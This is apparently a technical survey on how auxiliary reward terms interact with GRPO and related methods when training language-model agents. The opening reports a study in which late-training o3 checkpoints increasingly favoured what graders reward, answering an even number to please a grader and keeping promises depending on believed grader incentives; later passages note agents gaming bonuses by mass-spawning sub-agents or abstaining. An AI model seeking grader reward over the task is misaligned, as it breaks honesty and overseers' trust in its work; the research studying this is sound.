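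*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more common. In one example, a model from late in training answered 4 when it was asked for a random odd number and given a stray block of data showing that a grader rewarded even ones.

A model may distrust claims in its prompt, so the researchers changed its beliefs through further training instead. They wrote synthetic articles and textbooks about two equivalent ways of writing a loop in Python, and trained two copies of the same model on opposite versions. One copy learned that graders reward style A while users prefer style B, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then measured:

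grader gap = share of style A when the grader prefers A − share of style A when the grader prefers B

If the first copy uses style A 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. Setting the grader against another authority matters because a model that learned only what graders like might assume that users like it too.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training went on. When the documents instead put users, developers and a fictional EU law in conflict, the gaps stayed near zero. Honesty changed similarly. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then found it couldn't finish the task without it. Whether the model kept its promise depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded in the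 later version than in the earlier one.

The researchers checked the measure on a 120-billion-parameter open model that others had trained to hack rewards. The average gap for one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less for a second model, which had learned to hack less thoroughly.

The effect may not be universal. In December, vigji (2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find it. This was one person's course project, but the original result also comes from a single training run, so it is unclear how common the effect is.

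Højmark and colleagues followed one run and didn't compare different rewards, so their results don't show whether auxiliary terms make reward-seeking more or less likely. A toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL* suggests that the variety of training tasks may matter, because working out what a grader rewards helps with every grader, while a trick suited to one grader helps only with that one. In the model, reward-seeking comes to dominate if the tasks are varied enough, even if it is very rare at the start.

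Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Researchers could use it to test whether a particular auxiliary reward term spreads reward-seeking faster than a correctness score does.

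## Whether the trouble lies in the extra terms or in how they are combined

An agent that earned a reward of only 0.05 for abstaining learned to abstain on 99.9% of questions. Designers usually give an extra term a small weight so that it can't outweigh correctness, but GRPO's rescaling often cancels that weight. When an extra term does harm, the cause may be how the algorithm combines it with the score for the answer, rather than the term itself.

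### How a small bonus becomes a large one

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for valid format. On a hard question, all five rollouts give wrong answers, but four are in valid format. The rewards are 0.1 four times and 0 once, so the mean is 0.08 and the standard deviation is 0.04. GRPO gives each rollout in valid format an advantage of (0.1 − 0.08) ÷ 0.04 = +0.5, and the other rollout gets (0 − 0.08) ÷ 0.04 = −2. It gives the same advantages when four answers are right and one is wrong.

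A bonus of 0.01 would produce the same advantages. The bonus has a small effect only when some answers are right and others wrong. If one of the well-formed rollouts had been right, the rewards would be 1.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, and the gap in advantage between a well-formed wrong answer and a malformed one would shrink from 2.5 to about 0.24.

When success is rare, most of the groups of responses that GRPO samples contain no correct answer, so on most questions the agent can learn only from the bonus. This helps an agent that must learn the format before it can search. It does harm when the bonus rewards something that competes with answering, such as abstaining or stopping early.

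### Rescaling each reward separately

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with GRPO, which adds the rewards together before it compares rollouts and so can give the same advantages to groups that differ in important ways. The proposed method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), normalises each reward within the group before adding the results. It then rescales the advantages across the whole batch so that they don't grow with the number of rewards.

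Their example has two rollouts and two binary rewards, such as correctness and format. The table uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of rollouts, and omits the final rescaling.

| First rollout | Second rollout | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, malformed | Wrong, well-formed | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| Wrong, malformed | Right, well-formed | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
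| Right, malformed | Wrong, well-formed | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

GDPO gives a stronger update when the second rollout is better in both correctness and format. But when the two rewards have equal weights, a right answer in an invalid format still ties with a wrong answer in a valid format, because the differences cancel.

In larger groups, GDPO can even give a right answer a lower advantage than wrong ones. Suppose two of five answers are right, and one of those two is the only malformed rollout. GRPO gives that rollout −0.5, the same as the wrong answers. GDPO gives it 1.22 for correctness and −2 for format, a total of −0.78, while the wrong answers get −0.82 + 0.5 = −0.32. A lower weight for format avoids this, but the designer has to choose that weight.

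GDPO applies each reward's weight after normalising, so a small weight does reduce that reward's influence. In the group with five wrong answers, a weight of 0.1 gives format advantages of +0.05 and −0.2 instead of +0.5 and −2. If the designer instead scales the reward itself by 0.1, normalising cancels the scaling, and the format bonus has the same effect as a bonus of 1.

### GDPO with tool calls and search

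Liu, Dong and colleagues tested GDPO with *ToolRL*'s training examples and reward. They used four rollouts per question and trained each version five times. The table shows average accuracy on BFCL (the test of tool calls) and the share of outputs in the correct format.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| 1.5 billion | GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
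| 1.5 billion | GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| 1.5 billion | GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3 billion | None | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| 3 billion | GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| 3 billion | GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

Without the division, the model never learned the format, probably because correctness spans six points in this reward and format only one. When all responses in a group have the same correctness score, the division scales up the differences in format so that they count fully. Without it, the format signal stays small in every group. The same rescaling that inflates an unwanted bonus can therefore also help the model learn from a useful one.

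GDPO also changes the balance between the two rewards, because it gives both the same spread. This change alone probably doesn't explain the gain, since Qian and colleagues found that giving format and correctness the same maximum reward lowered accuracy.

*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) and *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) report similar comparisons on tool calls, made while testing their own methods. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compares the two algorithms on search agents. The table shows average accuracy. The test sets differ, so scores are comparable only within a row.

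| Study | Task and model | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| He, Bi and colleagues | Tool calls, 1.5 billion | 32.6% | 33.8% |
| He, Bi and colleagues | Tool calls, 3 billion | 36.3% | 35.6% |
| Mao and colleagues | Tool calls, 4 billion | 65.7% | 64.6% |
| Mao and colleagues | Tool calls, 8 billion | 68.6% | 68.9% |
| Liu, Mao and colleagues | Search, 3 billion, instruct | 38.4% | 41.6% |
| Liu, Mao and colleagues | Search, 3 billion, base | 40.3% | 42.2% |
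| Liu, Mao and colleagues | Search, 7 billion, instruct | 40.0% | 42.2% |
| Liu, Mao and colleagues | Search, 7 billion, base | 40.3% | 44.5% |

On tool calls, GDPO scored higher in two comparisons and lower in two, by about a point at most. Format improved slightly in both of Mao and colleagues' models. Their own method computes a separate update for each objective and removes from the lower-priority updates whatever overlaps with a higher-priority one. It scored about half a point above the better of the two algorithms at both model sizes.

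The results on search tasks are more consistent. Liu, Mao and colleagues built an agent that writes several queries at each step and merges what it finds into notes. The reward is the token F1 of the answer, plus 0.1 if the agent averages more than two queries per step and another 0.1 if the reference answer appears in its notes. The agent gets these bonuses only if its answer shares at least one word with the reference.

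For the 3-billion-parameter instruct model, they also report a version without the bonuses.

| Reward and algorithm | Average exact match |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 39.7% |
| Answer and both bonuses, GRPO | 38.4% |
| Answer and both bonuses, GDPO | 41.6% |

Compared with the answer-only reward, agents scored lower with the same two bonuses under GRPO and higher under GDPO. Few experiments test so directly whether the problem lies in the terms or in how they are combined. However, the answer-only score comes from an ablation of the GDPO agent, so the drop under GRPO may partly reflect the change of algorithm.

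Under GRPO, the agent quickly learned to write more queries, while its answers and notes improved more slowly. Liu, Mao and colleagues suggest that the easy bonus dominated the total reward. But in groups with both good and bad answers, GDPO with equal weights would give that bonus more influence than GRPO does. Since the agent earns the bonus only when its answer is at least partly right, increasing the bonus's influence may also have strengthened the incentive to answer well.

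### Rewarding brevity only when the answer is right

Liu, Dong and colleagues also studied how to give one objective priority over another. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, without tools. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and a response of at most 4,000 tokens earned another 1.

Shortening a response is much easier than solving a hard problem. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with a reward for short responses earned nearly all of that reward within about 100 steps, and its correctness fell over the same period.

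Moderate cuts to the weight of the length reward, the obvious remedy, had little effect on the 7-billion-parameter model. Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on the AIME 2024 contest by at most 1.3 percentage points, and the share clearly rose only at a weight of 0.25. The researchers then gave the length reward only to correct answers.

| Length reward | Algorithm | AIME accuracy | Overlong answers |
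|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| For any short answer | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| For any short answer | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| For short, correct answers | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| For short, correct answers | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the condition in place, a short wrong answer gets no reward, so when every answer in a group is wrong, they all score 0 and the model doesn't learn to be brief from them. GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose by 4.6 points, and it was the only version to beat the untrained model. AIME has only 30 questions, so this is a gain of between one and two questions, although the researchers averaged 16 attempts at each. On four other mathematics tests, adding the condition changed GDPO's accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.9 points. The comparison has no model trained on correctness alone, so it can't show how much rewarding brevity still lowered accuracy.

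C-GRPO also gives evidence credit only for correct answers, and its accuracy fell sharply when wrong answers could earn that credit too. This rule suits brevity, efficiency and evidence, which matter mostly when the answer is right. It suits format less well, because an agent that can't yet write a valid search needs credit before its answers are right.

The condition doesn't remove the inflation when all the answers are correct. If four of five correct answers are short, GRPO gives the long one an advantage of −2, the same as it would get if it were the only wrong answer in the group.

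GDPO's lead also shrank when the researchers added a third reward. In a programming experiment with rewards for passing tests and for short correct programs, GDPO's test pass rate was 1 to 3 points higher than GRPO's on four benchmarks. With the third reward, for code that runs without errors, their pass rates differed by at most 0.7 points, though GDPO's programs still had slightly fewer bugs and were less often too long.

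### Multiplying the parts of a score

Adding reward terms together lets an agent make up for failure on one with success on another. Multiplying them prevents this, because a zero in any term makes the product zero. In *ToolRLA*, Liu (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter assistant for investment advisers with a correctness score that multiplies three numbers: 1 if every tool the agent named exists and 0 otherwise, the share of required tools it called, and the accuracy of its parameters.

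Suppose a request needs two tools and the agent calls one of them with perfect parameters. Its reward is 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If it also calls a tool that doesn't exist, one factor becomes 0, so the reward drops to 0. Averaging the three factors instead would still give that rollout 0.5.

Liu compared three rewards on 500 queries from the assistant's users, starting from the same cold-started model.

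| Reward | Tasks completed | Tool errors |
|---|---|---|
| Success or failure only | 82% | 21% |
| Detailed, correctness parts added | 80% | 22% |
| Detailed, correctness parts multiplied | 88% | 15% |

The agent trained with the detailed reward did slightly worse than the one trained with the binary reward when the parts were added, but completed 6 percentage points more tasks when they were multiplied. According to Liu, adding the parts let the agent offset a wrong tool with good parameters, the flaw that Liu, Yin and colleagues had found in *ToolRL*'s reward. The test set is private, and the study reports no repeated runs. The 2-point difference between the first two rows is only ten queries.

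Multiplying the terms can also hide progress. If every rollout in a group names a tool that doesn't exist, all the correctness scores are 0, however good the rest of the calls are. A cold start on 4,200 example rollouts reduced this problem, since 45% of rollouts already had a correctness score above 0 when reinforcement learning began.

Only the correctness score is a product. The full reward adds up to 1 point each for format, correctness and efficiency, and subtracts 10 if the agent breaks a financial rule, for example by promising a return. The large penalty ensures that any compliant rollout scores higher than any violation, but it can distort the advantages of the other rollouts in the group. Suppose two rollouts are perfect and earn 3, two earn only the format point, and a fifth would be perfect but breaks a rule, so it earns −7. The mean is 0.2, so the two rollouts with only a format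 point get an advantage of +0.22, and GRPO makes those failures more likely. If the fifth rollout had earned 1 instead of −7, their advantage would have been −0.82. Violations fell below 3% of rollouts after 1,000 steps, so the distortion would mainly affect early training.

### Weights that follow the model's progress

He, Bi and colleagues argue that fixed weights cause trouble because a model learns different rewards at different speeds. On *ToolRL*'s task, correctness levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, and format started to improve quickly only after that. Once the model has mastered a reward, the small differences that remain between rollouts are mostly noise.

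GDPO can amplify this noise. In one of their examples, differences of 0.05 in the reward for a nearly mastered skill become advantages with a magnitude of 1.41, almost as large as the 1.73 from a skill the model is still learning. The noise then determines which of two rollouts ranks higher.

Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting (SAW) sets each reward's weight in proportion to its standard deviation divided by its mean across the batch. If 10% of rollouts have valid format, the format reward has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so its ratio is 3. If the correctness reward, shifted so that its minimum is 0, has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, its ratio is 0.2, and format gets 94% of the weight. Once 90% of rollouts have valid format, the format ratio is 0.33 and its share falls to 63% if correctness is unchanged.

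| Model | GRPO | GRPO with SAW | GDPO | GDPO with SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 32.55% | 33.53% | 33.82% | 34.02% |
| 3 billion | 36.27% | 36.35% | 35.58% | 36.62% |

SAW raised BFCL accuracy in all four comparisons, by 0.1 to 1.0 points. The accuracies are averages over four test runs, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs. SAW added less than 3% to the time of a training step, while an alternative that compares the gradients of the rewards added about 160% to 190%.

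SAW measures how much a reward varies, so it would give a large weight to a rarely earned bonus for brevity even if the designer cared little about brevity. He, Bi and colleagues therefore let the designer multiply the weights by separate priorities, but they tested only two rewards at a time. With GRPO, the weights also have no effect in groups where only one reward varies.

### Ranking instead of adding

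Some compromises between objectives never get the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights. Suppose one policy scores 1 for accuracy and 0 for efficiency, another scores 0 and 1, and a third scores 0.45 on both. If the weights add up to 1, the third policy always gets 0.45, while at least one of the others gets 0.5 or more. Yet neither of the others is better than the third on both objectives.

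ParetoPO, the method of Li, Qian and colleagues, therefore ranks rollouts by Pareto dominance. One rollout dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Rollouts that nothing dominates get rank 1, those that only rank-1 rollouts dominate get rank 2, and so on. The advantage is:

number of ranks − rank + 1 + β × (s − 0.5)

Here s is a rollout's weighted score relative to others of the same rank, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and β is at most 1. The weights therefore only separate rollouts of equal rank.

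The table applies this to the fragrance question, with weights of 0.6 for correctness and 0.4 for efficiency, and β = 1. Efficiency is 1 for a rollout that uses as few searches as the successful rollout with the fewest, and here each extra search multiplies it by 0.61.

| Rollout | Correctness | Efficiency | Rank | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 2 searches | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Right, 3 searches | 1 | 0.61 | 2 | 2.5 |
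| Wrong, 2 searches | 0 | 1.00 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Wrong, 9 searches | 0 | 0.03 | 3 | 1.0 |

Ranking doesn't guarantee that correctness comes first. A right answer after four searches would fall to rank 3, because the right answer after three searches dominates it. The wrong answer after two searches would stay at rank 2 and get a higher advantage, whatever the weights. If every answer is wrong but an earlier success has set the target number of searches, the ranks depend on efficiency alone. Ranking therefore shares a weakness with GRPO's rescaling, in that a minor objective can produce full-sized advantages.

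The reported results are still good. The table shows exact match and the average number of searches on two sets of questions.

| Base model | Method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Search-R1 | 40.4%, 1.4 searches | 31.2%, 1.8 searches |
| 3 billion | OTC | 44.4%, 1.0 | 36.5%, 1.4 |
| 3 billion | ParetoPO | 48.0%, 0.9 | 42.2%, 1.2 |
| 7 billion | Search-R1 | 39.9%, 1.7 | 34.1%, 2.1 |
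| 7 billion | OTC | 44.4%, 1.0 | 36.6%, 1.0 |
| 7 billion | ParetoPO | 50.1%, 0.9 | 45.2%, 0.9 |

Ranking accounts for only a small part of this lead. When Li, Qian and colleagues replaced it with ordinary GRPO advantages, the 3-billion-parameter model still scored 46.9% on Natural Questions with 1.0 searches, 6.5 points above Search-R1. Using fixed weights in place of the method's earlier stage, which adjusts the reward during training, lowered the score by only 0.7 points. Accuracy fell further, to 41.3%, when the weights were 0.2 for correctness and 0.8 for efficiency, while four more balanced or accuracy-heavy settings all scored between 47.5% and 48.0%.

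### Terms that fade out

A designer can also remove an auxiliary term once it is no longer needed. In *Kimi K2.5*, the main agent could exploit the bonus for starting sub-agents by starting many of them without dividing the task in a useful way. A second bonus, for sub-agents that finish their work, is meant to prevent this. Moonshot lowers the weights of both bonuses to zero during training so that the final policy optimises only the result.

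The main agent still has some incentive to work in parallel after the bonuses are gone, because Moonshot limits "critical steps", which count the main agent's steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent in each parallel batch. If the main agent takes one step to start three sub-agents that need 4, 5 and 9 steps, the count is 1 + 9 = 10 instead of 19. Starting more sub-agents saves critical steps only if it shortens the slowest one's work.

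*Kimi K2.5* reports that the finished system ran up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent on broad searches and raised F1 from 72.8% to 79.0%. These figures compare whole systems, so they don't isolate the effect of fading out the bonuses. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes the bonuses as temporary scaffolds that would do harm late in training, but notes that Moonshot hasn't published enough detail for others to reproduce the method.

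SPEAR and *ToolRL* provide more direct evidence. In SPEAR, a permanent bonus for tool calls lowered accuracy. In *ToolRL*, gradually shifting weight towards correctness helped two of three models.

In standard GRPO, gradually lowering a reward term's weight gradually reduces its influence only in groups with both correct and incorrect answers. In other groups, the term keeps nearly its full influence until the weight reaches zero. To make the change gradual in every group, a team could apply the weight after normalising, as GDPO does.

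### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that one kind of extra reward never changes which policy is best. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a survey of reinforcement learning for reasoning models, presents their result as the basis for safe reward shaping. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which could measure how close the agent is to an answer. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of:

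γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts. The same policies are optimal with and without the extra reward. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that for any extra reward that doesn't have this form, there is some task in which adding it makes a worse policy score highest.

The proof of the first part adds up the extra rewards over a rollout. Each potential appears once with a plus sign, when the agent reaches the state, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. With discounting included, everything in between cancels:

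total extra reward = γ^T × Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

T is the number of steps. If the last state always has a potential of 0, only −Φ(first state) remains. This term depends on the question, not on the agent's actions, so it shifts every policy's score equally and doesn't change their ranking.

The table shows an example for the fragrance question with γ = 1.

| State | Potential | Extra reward on reaching it |
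|---|---|---|
| Question received | 0 | – |
| Singer found | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Birthplace found | 1 | +0.5 |
| Rollout finished | 0 | −1 |

The agent gets credit for each useful search and loses all of that credit at the end. Repeating a search adds no credit because the potential doesn't change.

The guarantee requires the potential to depend only on the state, which for a language model agent is the question and all the text so far. The extra reward must use the same discount factor as the task, and every finished rollout must end at the same potential, normally 0. The designer also can't change the potential function halfway through a rollout, because the terms would no longer cancel.

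| Extra term | Meets the conditions? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for format or tool calls | No | The agent keeps the bonus at the end |
| Term for brevity, few searches or abstention | No | The designer wants a different policy to be best |
| Credit for annotated evidence | No | The agent keeps the credit, whatever it answers |
| IGPO's information gain | No | The agent keeps the gain, and the method normalises it |
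| TIPS | Closest | The reward follows the potential-based form |
| Terms that fade to zero | Not while they last | The final reward contains only the result |

IGPO's reward, the rise in the log probability of the correct answer, is a difference in potential, but the theorem's guarantee does not cover it. The theorem would require subtracting the total reward from the agent's searches when the agent finishes, which is 2.80 in the earlier example. IGPO does not subtract it, so the agent keeps the 2.80 even if it answers "Houston".

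Xie et al. designed TIPS around the theorem. Its potential comes from the teacher model, a frozen or periodically refreshed copy of the policy, so the potential can stay fixed during a rollout, unlike one that changes with every update.

Without discounting, the extra rewards from potential-based shaping add up to the same number for every rollout of a question, so GRPO removes them completely when it subtracts the group's mean. Potential-based shaping can therefore help only if the algorithm gives credit to individual steps instead of scoring only whole rollouts.

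The theorem also doesn't guarantee faster learning. *Scaling of Search and Learning* warns that poorly chosen shaping can harm training, and mentions a study in which shaping with another policy's estimates of future reward did so. The theorem doesn't help with rewards for brevity, efficiency and abstention, because the designer wants those rewards to change which policy is best. The designer still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for one fewer search.
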